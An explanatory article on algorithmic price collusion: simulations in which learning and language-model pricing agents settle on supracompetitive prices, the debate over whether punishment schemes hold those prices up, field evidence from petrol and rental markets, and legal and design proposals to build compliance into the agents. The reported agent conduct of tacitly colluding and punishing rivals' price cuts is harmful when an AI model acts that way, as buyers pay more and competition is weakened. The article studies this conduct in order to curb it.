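# Building competition-law compliance into profit-maximizing pricing agents

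## How pricing software reaches collusive prices, and what the law forbids

A pricing agent is software that chooses prices for a firm. Some agents follow fixed rules, such as matching the cheapest rival but never selling below cost. Others learn from the results of earlier prices, and the newest use a language model to reason about prices. The firm or person an agent acts for is its principal, who usually wants as much profit as possible. Airlines and hotels have used pricing agents for decades. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Using job advertisements, economists at the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, found that larger and more productive firms are more likely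 to adopt AI pricing, and that adopters then grow faster and become more profitable.

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids firms to agree with one another on prices. Legislators wrote it with managers in mind who meet, telephone or write to each other. Software that maximizes profit can hold prices above the competitive level without such communication, by reacting to what rivals charge. Building compliance into a pricing agent therefore requires knowing how prices get that high and how much of the process the law prohibits.

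### Why firms undercut each other, and what can stop them

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, the economist Joseph Harrington (2019) uses the smallest market in which the problem appears, with two firms that each choose between two prices. Each cell below lists firm I's profit first.

| | Firm II charges low | Firm II charges high |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm I charges low** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
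| **Firm I charges high** | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

Suppose the firms set prices only once. If firm II charges the low price, firm I earns 2 by doing the same and 1 by charging more. If firm II charges the high price, firm I earns 4 by matching it and 6 by undercutting. Firm I therefore does better with the low price in either case. Firm II faces the same payoffs, so both charge the low price and earn 2 each, although they would earn 4 each if both charged the high price. The low price is the competitive price, also called the Bertrand–Nash price, at which no firm could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. The high price is the joint-monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose because it yields a combined profit of 8, compared with 7 or 4 for the other combinations in the table. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive.

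Firms rarely compete only once, though, so undercutting can lower a firm's later profits. Suppose each firm charges the high price as long as both did so last period, and otherwise charges the low price from then on. A firm that undercuts gains 2 today (6 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later period (2 instead of 4). It weighs those later losses by the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm or its agent gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Staying at the high price is worth 4/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so staying is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. The threat to charge the low price is believable because once both firms charge it, neither gains by raising its price alone.

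The punishment must last more than one period to deter undercutting. With these profits, one period of low prices would take back only 2δ of the 2 that the undercutter gained, so the firm would break even only if it valued next period's profit as much as this period's. Frequent repricing raises the discount factor per period, δ, because each period is shorter. An agent that changes its prices every day loses almost nothing by waiting one more period for profit, so its δ is very close to 1.

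Economists call a rule of this kind a reward–punishment scheme, in which a firm keeps its prices high if its rivals do and lowers them if a rival cuts its price. Harrington defines collusion as the use of such a scheme, which makes rivals' future prices depend on a firm's current price. High prices alone do not qualify, because firms could also get them by lobbying a government for a price floor. Firms can set up a scheme by talking. If they establish one only by reacting to one another, without communicating or agreeing, the result is tacit collusion.

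Such a rule is easy to write into software because the agent needs to remember only last period's two prices. It is harder to work out mathematically whether software would learn the rule on its own, because both agents are learning at once and the best rule for each keeps changing. Economists have mostly studied the question by simulation.

### The standard simulated market

Nearly all of these simulations share one market, so its numbers come up again and again. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. Customers choose between firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing, according to a formula known as logit demand. Firm 1's share of customers is

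q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 2 stands for the quality of each product, the 0.25 for how differently customers rate them, and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. A firm's profit is (price − 1) × share. In this market the competitive price is about 1.473 and the joint-monopoly price about 1.925. Each firm earns roughly 0.223 at the first of these prices and 0.337 at the second.

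Researchers report results on two scales. The price index shows how far the average price lies between the two benchmarks:

price index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the joint-monopoly price. The profit gain is the same calculation with profits in place of prices. The two can differ widely because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.699, halfway between the two prices, the price index is 0.50 but the profit gain is about 0.71. So a profit gain of 85 percent does not mean that prices have risen 85 percent of the way to the monopoly price.

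### What Calvano and colleagues found

The founding experiment is that of Calvano and colleagues. Their agents used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each agent may charge any of 15 prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the joint-monopoly price, and observes the two prices of the period before. That makes 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to try in each, a table of 3,375 cells. Every cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the agent updates the one cell it has just used:

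new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × best Q in the new situation)

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment and the discount factor δ was 0.95. In each period, the agent either explores by picking a price at random or charges the price with the highest Q. The probability of exploring starts at 1, is still about two thirds after 100,000 periods and falls below 2 percent after a million. The researchers gave the agents no information about demand, their rival or collusion, and no way to exchange messages. They ran 1,000 sessions and stopped each one when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

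The average profit gain was 85 percent with two firms. It fell to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four, a slower decline than experimenters usually see among human subjects. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, the gain stayed between 70 and 90 percent. Unequal costs and random swings in demand lowered it only moderately. Random entry and exit by one of the firms lowered it most, to a little under 60 percent.

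To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues froze the learned pricing rules and forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The rival responded by cutting its own price, typically from the shared 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Both agents' prices then climbed back within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the agent that made it in more than 95 percent of cases. The researchers concluded from this and two further checks that the software had learned genuine tacit collusion, enforced by punishment. In the first check, the agents gave future profits little weight (a δ of 0.35), and the profit gain shrank to 16 percent, of which the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 points. In the second, agents with no memory of past prices made only modest gains.

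### The dispute over punishment

Other researchers have reproduced the high prices many times but have found less support for the claim that punishment sustains them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and got an average price index of 0.668, a price of about 1.775. At that price the profit gain is roughly 0.87, which matches the original 85 percent. They also confirmed that a forced one-period price cut is unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But when they forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival responded with the same sort of price drop that follows a cut, as Epivent and Lambin had already noticed. In nine pairs out of ten, the agents' frozen rules led back to the same prices from all 225 starting situations. Calvano and colleagues had reported much the same for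 92 percent of their sessions and concluded that the agents restart cooperation after any deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude instead that prices would have returned after any disturbance, so the return is no evidence of a punishment rule. They also matched the agents with a scripted opponent that charged a high price until someone undercut it and a low one ever after, and 77 percent of the agents undercut it within four periods.

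Their most damaging result is that the agents were missing out on profit. For each agent, they calculated the best possible plan against its partner's fixed pricing rule, accounting for the partner's reactions over the whole future. Following that plan would have raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and in all but one of 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could have done better. If a more profitable plan was available all along, the threat of punishment cannot be what kept prices up. On this reading, prices stay high because neither agent ever tries profitable undercutting once random exploration has died away.

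That result is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where about half the sessions ended with both agents playing a best response along the path prices actually took, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the findings are compatible because, as they read it, the earlier procedure checked single departures from the rule rather than whole alternative plans. Their main sample also trained for a fixed two million periods instead of stopping when the agents settled. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping condition, the available gain fell to 10.4 percent, which is still not negligible. Five pairs is a small sample, and a larger run under the original conditions would help settle the question.

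Researchers call collusion "genuine" if a reward–punishment scheme sustains it and "spurious" if the algorithms have merely failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) suggests that spurious collusion need not be fragile, although Calvano and colleagues argued that a firm has a reason to replace software that forgoes profit. It proves that, for any number of Q-learning firms and any finite list of prices, supracompetitive prices can lock in once experimentation ends, and it gives a lower bound on the probability that they emerge. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) likewise disputes the prevailing view that software which reaches high prices without threats must be so poor that no firm would choose it.

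Buyers pay the same price either way, but the difference matters to anyone drafting a rule. Spurious collusion does not meet Harrington's definition of collusion, and a ban on software that punishes price cuts could fail to cover it.

These results may not carry over to real markets. The agents took between several hundred thousand and several million periods to learn, which means years at a few minutes per period. Training them in a simulator first is of limited help, because what they learn is specific to the partner they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained agents with agents they hadn't trained with, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. There is no recovery with learning switched off, and in that case Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the price index fall from 0.669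 to 0.134. There is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, according to the overview *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

Newer methods weaken some of these objections. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) applies a modern reinforcement-learning method, average-reward soft actor-critic, to the same kind of market. In some runs, the agents learned collusive prices much faster than Q-learners do, and each agent's rule was a best response to the other's, a property critics find missing in Q-learning. Garra (2026) recounts in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that language-model agents also reach supracompetitive prices in this kind of market, and they need no training in it.

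### Prices in real markets

Field evidence is scarcer, and in none of it could researchers examine the software itself. The clearest evidence is from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set prices. Adoption raised margins only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Better demand forecasting would be expected to help a lone adopter or a local monopolist too, so this pattern looks more like softened competition. The data cannot show whether the programs were punishing price cuts or had never learned to make them.

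Many US landlords take price recommendations from the same vendor, RealPage, which bought its main competitor in 2017. The largest study, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), covers buildings in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of them used such software. During the recession of 2008–2010, adopters cut rents and filled more flats than comparable non-adopters, and in the recovery they raised rents faster. These findings are benign, because software that tracks demand well should behave this way. But where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same program, adopters charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Tracking demand would by itself move rents and occupancy in the same direction.

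Unobserved costs could still produce that pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim estimated a full model of rental demand and tested whether adopters' pricing fitted better with maximizing their own profit or their joint profit. Before the 2017 merger, joint profit fitted better among users of the same program, but not across users of different programs. They estimated the resulting markup at $25 per flat per month in 2019, across about 4.2 million flats. That comes to nearly $1.3 billion a year, though the paper gives about $1.5 billion. Their slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference six days later give $53 per flat, so the size of the effect is best treated as unsettled. The slides also carry a disclaimer that the result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

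Rents are an imperfect test of the simulation results, because landlords whose shared vendor pools their data are in a different position from two programs that learn separately and interact only through the market. Pooled information can change prices even when nobody coordinates, and Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) have begun trying to separate this effect from that of coordination in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

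Automated pricing does not always raise prices, either. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao repeatedly collected data from nearly 2,400 Amazon product searches and found that prices fall in categories where algorithmic pricing is widespread and shoppers consider few options before buying. Together, the field studies support the conclusion that pricing software has probably raised prices in some concentrated markets where competitors all use it, but not that it does so wherever firms install it.

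### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts interpret all three terms as requiring an agreement, which the Supreme Court has described as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Concerted practices include looser forms of coordination than a contract, but neither law covers a firm that merely adapts on its own to what its rivals do.

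In both systems, the offence lies in how firms came to restrain competition. Neither high prices nor a reward–punishment scheme is illegal in itself. Harrington writes that successful plaintiffs in the US have almost always had evidence of an overt act of communication. Without such communication, firms that watch each other and keep prices high are engaged in conscious parallelism, which is lawful.

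Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge and later a Supreme Court justice, explained this result in *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* in 1988. He wrote that such pricing is undesirable, but that it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it. A court would have to order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors were likely to react, and no sensible firm can do that in any market. Coordination is also hard to prove. When one petrol station raises its price and the station across the road follows, both may be responding to a higher wholesale price, or the second may have accepted an invitation to collude. The prices look the same in either case, and nobody can inspect the manager's strategy to find out which it was.

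Harrington applies this to two learning programs and finds no violation, assuming they use only ordinary market data and send no extraneous messages. There is no communication apart from the prices. The managers adopted their software independently and did not foresee what it would do, so there was no meeting of minds between them. Harrington also doubts that a court would attribute to the programs themselves the mutual understanding that an agreement requires. The US Department of Justice took a similar view in 2017, when it called independent adoption of the same or similar pricing algorithms "unlikely to lead to antitrust liability".

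Harrington wrote before the rent cases, and the law and its enforcement have since changed, chiefly for software that uses competitors' private data. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and settled in November 2025. Several US cities have also passed ordinances. Minneapolis, for example, has barred algorithmic devices that use nonpublic competitor data to advise on rents since March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). But the agreement requirement still protects the owner of a program that learns from public prices and its own sales, unless lawmakers redefine the offence, as some scholars propose.

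Some lawyers think the existing law is enough. Gosselin and co-authors, whom Harrington quotes, argue that software is always the product of its programmers, who can program it to comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington responds that under current case law, complying would mean that the agent must not exchange messages with rival agents, just as managers must not. Calvano's agents never exchanged messages, so they would comply while earning 85 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

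The principal has no reason to object either. In Harrington's opening example, a manager buys a learning program she does not understand, sees profits rise over some months, and keeps it. The agent has done what she asked, but customers are worse off. At the price of about 1.775 that Q-learners typically reach in the simulated market, buyers pay a fifth more than at the competitive price, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6 percent to 17 percent.

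## Turning the legal prohibition into a rule software can follow

If neither a pricing agent nor its principal has a reason to avoid collusion, someone has to build the restraint into the software. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, was an early advocate of this. In a Berlin speech in March 2017, she said that "not all algorithms will have been to law school" and that a few might collude with each other. In 2018, Politico quoted her telling businesses to "ensure antitrust compliance by design" and warning that they would be held responsible for what their automated systems did. The economist Ai Deng soon wrote a paper on algorithmic antitrust compliance, *From the Dark Side to the Bright Side*.

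More concrete proposals followed. *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination* (Gal, 2023) reviews many of them, including a 2020 suggestion by Calvano, Harrington and colleagues that a regulator approve each pricing algorithm before a firm may use it. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, a 2026 law-review article by Sethi, uses Vestager's phrase to argue that firms should be liable even for collusion that no employee intended, because they would then design and train their agents to avoid it.

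Building compliance into a pricing agent requires a rule that a programmer can write down. Gal asks whether coding an agent with the goal "Never breach antitrust law" would remove the harm. It would not, because agents that reach high prices without an agreement do not breach the law.

### Why a ban on messages is not enough

The ban on communicating with rivals is the part of the law that translates easily into code. In the early 1990s, US airlines posted planned fare increases in a shared database days before they took effect. They attached codes linking fares on different routes, which rivals could interpret but passengers could not. If nobody matched an increase, the airline postponed it so that rivals could still do so. A 1994 settlement, which Sethi describes, required the airlines to stop using the codes for anything beyond basic fare information and to stop announcing increases in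 advance, except in widely advertised sales. A programmer could impose much the same terms on a pricing agent by restricting what it may write in each field and letting it post only prices at which customers can buy today.

The agent could still signal through its prices, which customers need to see. In *White v. R.M. Packer*, decided in 2011, customers accused four of the nine petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard of fixing prices, which averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. There was no evidence of an express agreement, and the court attributed the similar prices to how easily each station could watch the others and respond. The stations argued that they could not be expected to stop posting their prices, and the court agreed.

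### Harrington's proposal to ban pricing rules

Harrington thinks the law settled for banning communication because courts cannot observe a manager's thinking. But a pricing agent's strategy can in principle be observed, because an expert can read its code or feed it data and see what prices it sets. Harrington therefore proposes a *per se* prohibition on certain pricing algorithms that support supracompetitive prices. Using such an algorithm would be illegal even without proof of an agreement, and showing that it also did some good would be no defence.

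A market with two firms and two prices illustrates his idea. An agent in it needs to remember only last period's prices, so its whole strategy fits in one row of a table.

| Firm I's rule | Both charged high | Only firm I undercut | Only firm II undercut | Both charged low | Harrington's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | low | low | low | low | allowed |
| Always high | high | high | high | high | allowed |
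| Match the rival | high | high | low | low | banned |
| Punish for one period | high | low | low | high | banned |
| Punish for ever | high | low | low | low | banned |

In this market the ban covers every rule that makes firm I's price depend on firm II's previous price. An agent may charge any price, including the high one, as long as it cannot reward or punish the other firm. Agents can learn banned rules. Harrington cites an early two-price experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which agents used the one-period punishment strategy 43 percent of the time and the strategy of always charging the low price only 18.3 percent of the time. Learning to collude took 165,000 periods on average, or about 115 days for an agent that reprices every minute.

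In a footnote, Harrington warns against applying this version of the ban to real markets, and the standard simulated market shows why. Suppose firm 2 charges the joint-monopoly price of 1.925. If firm 1 cares only about this period's profit, its best price is about 1.66, well above the competitive price of 1.473, because firm 2's high price leaves it more customers. A perfectly competitive agent therefore also raises its price when its rival does, though by less. If both firms kept responding this way to each other's last price, their prices would fall from 1.925 to 1.66, 1.55 and 1.51, and continue towards 1.473.

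For real markets, Harrington would bar pricing agents from setting prices to influence rivals. An agent may use rivals' past prices to estimate demand and may forecast their next ones. It may not raise its price on condition that rivals follow, or keep its price up because a cut would start a price war. He lists four legitimate benefits of pricing software: estimating demand, finding the best price for current conditions, adjusting quickly, and tailoring prices to customers. None of these requires influencing rivals. Estimating demand may hinder collusion because price experiments disrupt coordination, and tailoring prices may hinder it because rivals have trouble monitoring personalized prices.

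Any actual list of banned algorithms will contain mistakes. If it leaves out a collusive algorithm, buyers go on overpaying, and if it includes a competitive one, the market loses a useful tool. Harrington compares possible lists by a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(banned, given that the algorithm is collusive) / Pr(banned, given that it is competitive)

In an invented example, a broad ban catches 90 percent of collusive algorithms and 45 percent of competitive ones, a ratio of 2. A narrower ban that catches 60 percent and 3 percent has a ratio of 20, and most people would prefer it. But a ban that catches only 5 percent and 0.1 percent has a ratio of 50 and leaves nearly all the collusion in place, so Harrington wants a reasonably high ratio rather than the highest possible one. If every property that helps agents collude also made them more efficient, no list of banned properties would have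 a high ratio, and the prohibition would either catch almost nothing or deter firms from using useful software.

Harrington leaves open which properties of pricing rules should be banned and proposes a way to find them. Researchers would run many learning algorithms in simulated markets, look for properties that the pricing rules have when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive, and then rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden. A ban is good if high prices become rarer and competitive prices stay as they were. Firms could then have their software test itself periodically for the forbidden properties or, where feasible, prevent it from adopting a rule that has them.

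### Three ways to write the rule

Harrington's rule targets the reward–punishment scheme. A lawmaker could instead forbid supracompetitive prices themselves, or require each agent always to make the best response to the market. The table applies each rule to three situations.

| | No reward–punishment scheme | No supracompetitive outcome | Always the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A firm matches a rival's cost-driven price rise** | allows it | allows it if the benchmark moves with costs | allows it |
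| **A price leader in a two-station town** | forbids it | forbids it | forbids it only if rivals' prices count as fixed |
| **Prices rise with no threat** | allows it | forbids it | forbids one seller's conduct |

When the wholesale price of petrol rises, one station may raise its price and another may match it. An inspector applying a rule about outcomes can judge this correctly only by knowing the stations' costs. In the standard market, an increase in cost from 1 to 1.1 raises the competitive price from 1.473 to about 1.563. An inspector who missed the increase would calculate a price index of 0.20 for two firms that were competing as hard as before. The best-response rule requires the same cost figure. To apply the ban on reward–punishment schemes, the inspector has to hold the agent's costs fixed and change only the rival's price. An agent that had been responding to its costs will then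 adjust its price slightly, as any competitor would, but will not match the rival's price.

The second case is harder. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described it in a 2017 speech. A gas station owner raises the price by five cents at six in the morning and reverses the increase at ten because no competitor has followed. According to an FTC complaint that Sethi summarizes, Amazon automated this with software called Project Nessie, which predicted whether other online shops would follow a price increase, raised the price where it expected them to, and withdrew the increase if they did not. The FTC says Nessie earned Amazon over $1 billion in net profit from 2016 to 2018.

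Harrington draws the line at influence, which rules this out because the increase depends on the rival matching it. A ban on supracompetitive outcomes would also rule it out, provided someone can establish the competitive price. On Martha's Vineyard, that would have meant deciding how much of the 56 cents came from the cost of supplying an island.

Whether the best-response rule forbids price leadership depends on what the agent must take as given. In the two-price market, an agent whose rival is charging the high price must undercut if it treats the rival's *price* as fixed. But if it treats the rival's *way of reacting* as fixed, and the rival punishes every cut with low prices, a patient agent does best by keeping its price high. Two such agents will collude while each responds optimally to the other. An instruction to "maximize profit given the market" therefore does not rule this out.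 The instruction has to specify that the agent takes rivals' prices as given and ignores how they will react. Judge Breyer thought no court could give a firm that order, but a programmer can easily give it to software.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* provides the third case. In its simplest market, two sellers with no costs face a buyer who will pay up to 1 and always buys from the cheaper seller. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as any single fixed price would have. The second draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, whatever the first seller does, so it cannot make threats.

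A simplified version shows how prices rise anyway. Let the second seller charge *p* or more with probability 1/(*ep*), where *e* is about 2.718 and *p* lies anywhere between 1/*e* (about 0.37) and 1. The first seller then earns roughly *p* × 1/(*ep*) = 1/*e* on average at any price in that range, because a lower price wins more sales but the lower margin cancels the gain. A slight change to the distribution makes a price just under 1 the most profitable, and the first seller learns to charge it. The second seller, now usually the cheaper of the two, also earns about 1/*e*. The buyer pays 2/*e*, or about 0.74, whereas full competition would bring the price close to zero. The paper proves the general result with smaller constants and gives numerical evidence that the price is at least 2/*e* of the monopoly price. It also shows that, if the first seller uses a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm,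 the second can choose a distribution such that neither gains by switching software.

A ban on reward–punishment schemes would miss this. The crude version, which bars an agent from reacting to a rival's past prices, would be worse, because it would prohibit the conduct of the first seller, who is trying to compete, and allow that of the second. The best-response rule correctly allows the first seller's conduct and prohibits the second's. Given the first seller's prices, the second could have earned nearly 1 in each period by charging slightly less, and the formal regret measure that economists propose for audits detects this kind of missed profit. But one seller ignoring the rule is enough to raise prices, and the compliant seller profits from that too.

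A ban on supracompetitive outcomes is the broadest of the three rules but the least useful to a programmer, because an agent controls only its own price and is not given the competitive price. The best-response rule is the most promising as a design specification because it gives the agent something to calculate at every step. Its weakness is that the owner gives up the extra profit from tacit collusion and gets nothing in return unless the law requires the rule.

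### Does existing law already forbid it?

Harrington concludes that collusion by learning agents does not violate the Sherman Act, and looks for a new prohibition in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". Sethi argues that no new prohibition is necessary because tacit collusion is already concerted action, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits when it restrains trade unreasonably. On this account, one seller makes an offer by raising its price, and the other accepts by raising its own. The legal scholars Richard Posner and Donald Turner disagreed in the 1960s about whether to punish tacit collusion, but both accepted that it is concerted action.

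Sethi argues that courts tolerate tacit collusion for two practical reasons. Parallel prices are poor proof of collusion, and the only possible remedies, hiding prices from the public or having judges set them, would do more harm than the collusion itself. When neither reason applies, courts do find what they call a tacit agreement. In *United States v. Foley*, an estate agent told competitors at a private dinner that he was raising his commission from six to seven percent and did not care what they did. Several of them followed. Customers learned nothing from the announcement, and a court could forbid such announcements without harming anyone. Sethi puts collusive pricing agents in the same category, because experts can examine the software for proof and a judge can order the firm to delete or retrain it.

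Ohlhausen answered arguments of this kind by suggesting that we replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" and ask whether the conduct is still illegal. By this test, a program may watch the station across the road and match its prices if Bob may do the same. Sethi replies that software differs from Bob, or from a pair of binoculars, because it contains a fixed set of rules for acting on the data it collects, and that a court can forbid the collusive rules while allowing the others.

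So far the courts have not accepted this. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, a federal appeals court held that competing hotels which separately licensed the same pricing software had engaged only in parallel conduct, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Two firms that each train their own agent have even less in common than those hotels. The FTC's Section 5 claim about Project Nessie survived Amazon's motion to dismiss, but it concerned one company's conduct and survived on allegations that Amazon meant to weaken competition. An appeals court ruled in 1984 that, without a tacit agreement, Section 5 requires some sign of oppressiveness, such as anticompetitive intent. Harrington's own approach may therefore fail in the case he cares about most, where a manager buys a learning program without understanding it and has no anticompetitive intent.

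Sethi's argument also depends on an algorithm's collusive properties being separate from its useful ones. The article quotes Harrington in support, but in the original sentence Harrington first warns that the question needs "a comprehensive and rigorous examination" before anyone can draw conclusions, and then describes the separation as what "a first cut suggests". The proposed tests also don't distinguish collusive algorithms from competitive ones as cleanly as the argument requires. Sethi calls a rule that sets the price at 0.998 times a rival's price unambiguously collusive, because competitive firms take the market price as given. That is true of markets with many sellers, but when there are only two, competitive firms do respond to each other, and a newcomer trying to win customers might well use that rule. For learning agents, Sethi would force a price cut and watch for punishment,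 but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same response when they forced a price increase. The theory is a serious interpretation of why courts spare tacit collusion, but its claim that banning the algorithmic kind would carry little risk of error is premature.

### Gal's doubts about any such rule

Gal agrees that regulating an agent's pricing rules addresses the root of the problem, but doubts that it will work. One obstacle is that courts have treated tacit collusion as lawful for decades, and changing that might require legislation, which is slow to pass.

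Another difficulty is identifying which pricing rules to forbid. Whether a rule leads to coordination depends on the market around it, so a regulator would have to decide how many rivals to assume, how similar their products are, what software they use and how long the agents have to learn. Firms often customize their algorithms, so a finding about one may not apply to another. A rule that was harmless with five competitors may become collusive when two of them leave, and a firm that cannot predict this will hesitate to invest in the software. In a deep-learning system, which stores what it has learned across a very large number of numerical weights, there may be no separate collusive part to remove, so the regulator would have to ban the whole agent.

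Harrington suggests that an agent's way of responding to rivals could be relatively stable even while the agent keeps adjusting its pricing rule. That would partly solve the problem, because a regulator would not have to start again after every update. Nobody has shown that the systems firms actually use are stable in this way.

Gal considers the remedy the most fundamental difficulty, because economists cannot say how much weight an agent should give to rivals' prices to benefit buyers most in the long run. Too much weight permits collusion, while too little makes the firm slow to respond to market changes and may discourage investment. Giving those prices no weight might not stop collusion either, since an agent can learn that high prices are profitable by trying them. Posner, whom Gal cites, concluded that preventing an agent from coordinating might require it to ignore demand as well,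 because the demand for a firm's product already reflects how its rivals react. Harrington points to a similar problem in lending, where software that may not use an applicant's race can often infer it from address, income and education.

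## Restricting the data a pricing algorithm may use

Regulating how an agent reacts to its rivals requires deciding which reactions are acceptable, and Gal doubts that economists can do this. A prohibited-input rule avoids that decision by barring the agent from using certain data, since its price cannot depend on data it never receives.

In Harrington's two-price market, withholding the rival's past price from a pricing agent cuts its possible pricing rules from 16 to four. An agent that remembers both firms' prices from the last period faces four situations and can charge either price in each, which gives 16 rules. Without the rival's price, it can't distinguish a period in which both firms charged high from one in which only the rival undercut. The only rules left are to always charge low, always charge high, repeat its own last price, or switch every period. The agent can't match the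 rival or punish it for undercutting, whether for one period or for ever. An inspector can enforce this restriction with a record of which data go into the software, without a theory of collusion.

A restriction may apply to rivals' confidential records, the prices rivals post publicly, or the agent's own memory of past prices. US law has so far dealt almost entirely with confidential records.

### The RealPage and Greystar settlements

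RealPage estimates that it controls at least 80 percent of the US market for rent-pricing software. The complaint reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) alleges that two of its products collected data from competing landlords every night, including signed leases, discounts and expected vacancies. RealPage told one landlord that such data could reveal opportunities for "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase" that day.

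The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, distinguishes between using data in *runtime operation*, when the software prices a particular flat, and in *model training*, when RealPage builds the forecasting models that the software relies on. A rule that covered only runtime operation would still let the software use models trained on rivals' data.

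In live pricing, RealPage may no longer use the nonpublic data it holds on other owners' buildings, with two exceptions. For a building with less than two years of records, it may use data from a building in another metropolitan area, provided the owner has nothing comparable and no competing owner nearby relies on the same data. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024, but it may not carry out new ones.

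For training, other owners' nonpublic data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from an active lease. Only about 7 percent of US leases run for more than a year, so the settlement treats any lease data older than 16 months as coming from an inactive lease. Only one of RealPage's three models, the one that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer, may use other owners' rents. The three models may distinguish between states but not smaller areas, and any future model trained on other owners' nonpublic data must not distinguish between places at all. RealPage must retrain models that do not meet these terms.

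The geographic limit probably matters more than the age limit. If a firm in Harrington's example needs *k* periods to notice that its rival has undercut it, the undercutter earns 6 in each of those periods and 2 ever after, so staying at the high price is at least as profitable whenever δᵏ is at least one half. The threat of a permanent price war starting 12 months late would therefore still deter a landlord with a discount factor of 0.95 per year from undercutting. The age limit does prevent the software from following what the neighbours charge this week. But the geographic limit prevents it from directing a price war at the building that cut its rent, because the model cannot distinguish one city from another.

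Other terms change the product. According to the complaint, the software never recommended rents below a floor calculated from competitors' data, but it did recommend rents above the corresponding ceiling. Landlords must now be able to allow recommendations as far below the floor as above the ceiling. Landlords also choose the limits on daily increases and decreases, which must be equal. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make them hard to reject. It also may not lower the number of flats that the software aims to let, because that would raise the recommended rent.

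A monitor chosen by the Justice Department and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The monitor may inspect the source code, interview staff and obtain documents showing how RealPage trains its models. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

The live-use ban does not cover data a landlord types in about a competitor's building, because its definition of other owners' data excludes such entries. RealPage may not train on these entries or show them to other landlords, but its software may apparently still use them to price that landlord's own building. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked the department how much of this data RealPage could use and why that was consistent with the settlement's goals. The concern is practical because,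 according to the department itself, landlords have entered confidential competitor data by hand into LRO, RealPage's third product. The department stood by the settlement in its *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026) after considering eight comments.

Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, settled separately on stricter terms. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026), which took effect on 2 March, bars Greystar from using software that relies on other owners' nonpublic data in live pricing, or that was ever trained on such data, however old. It also bars software that pools data from buildings Greystar manages for different owners. Greystar may not ask competing landlords for confidential data or use what they supply, which closes the gap for typed-in data for Greystar.

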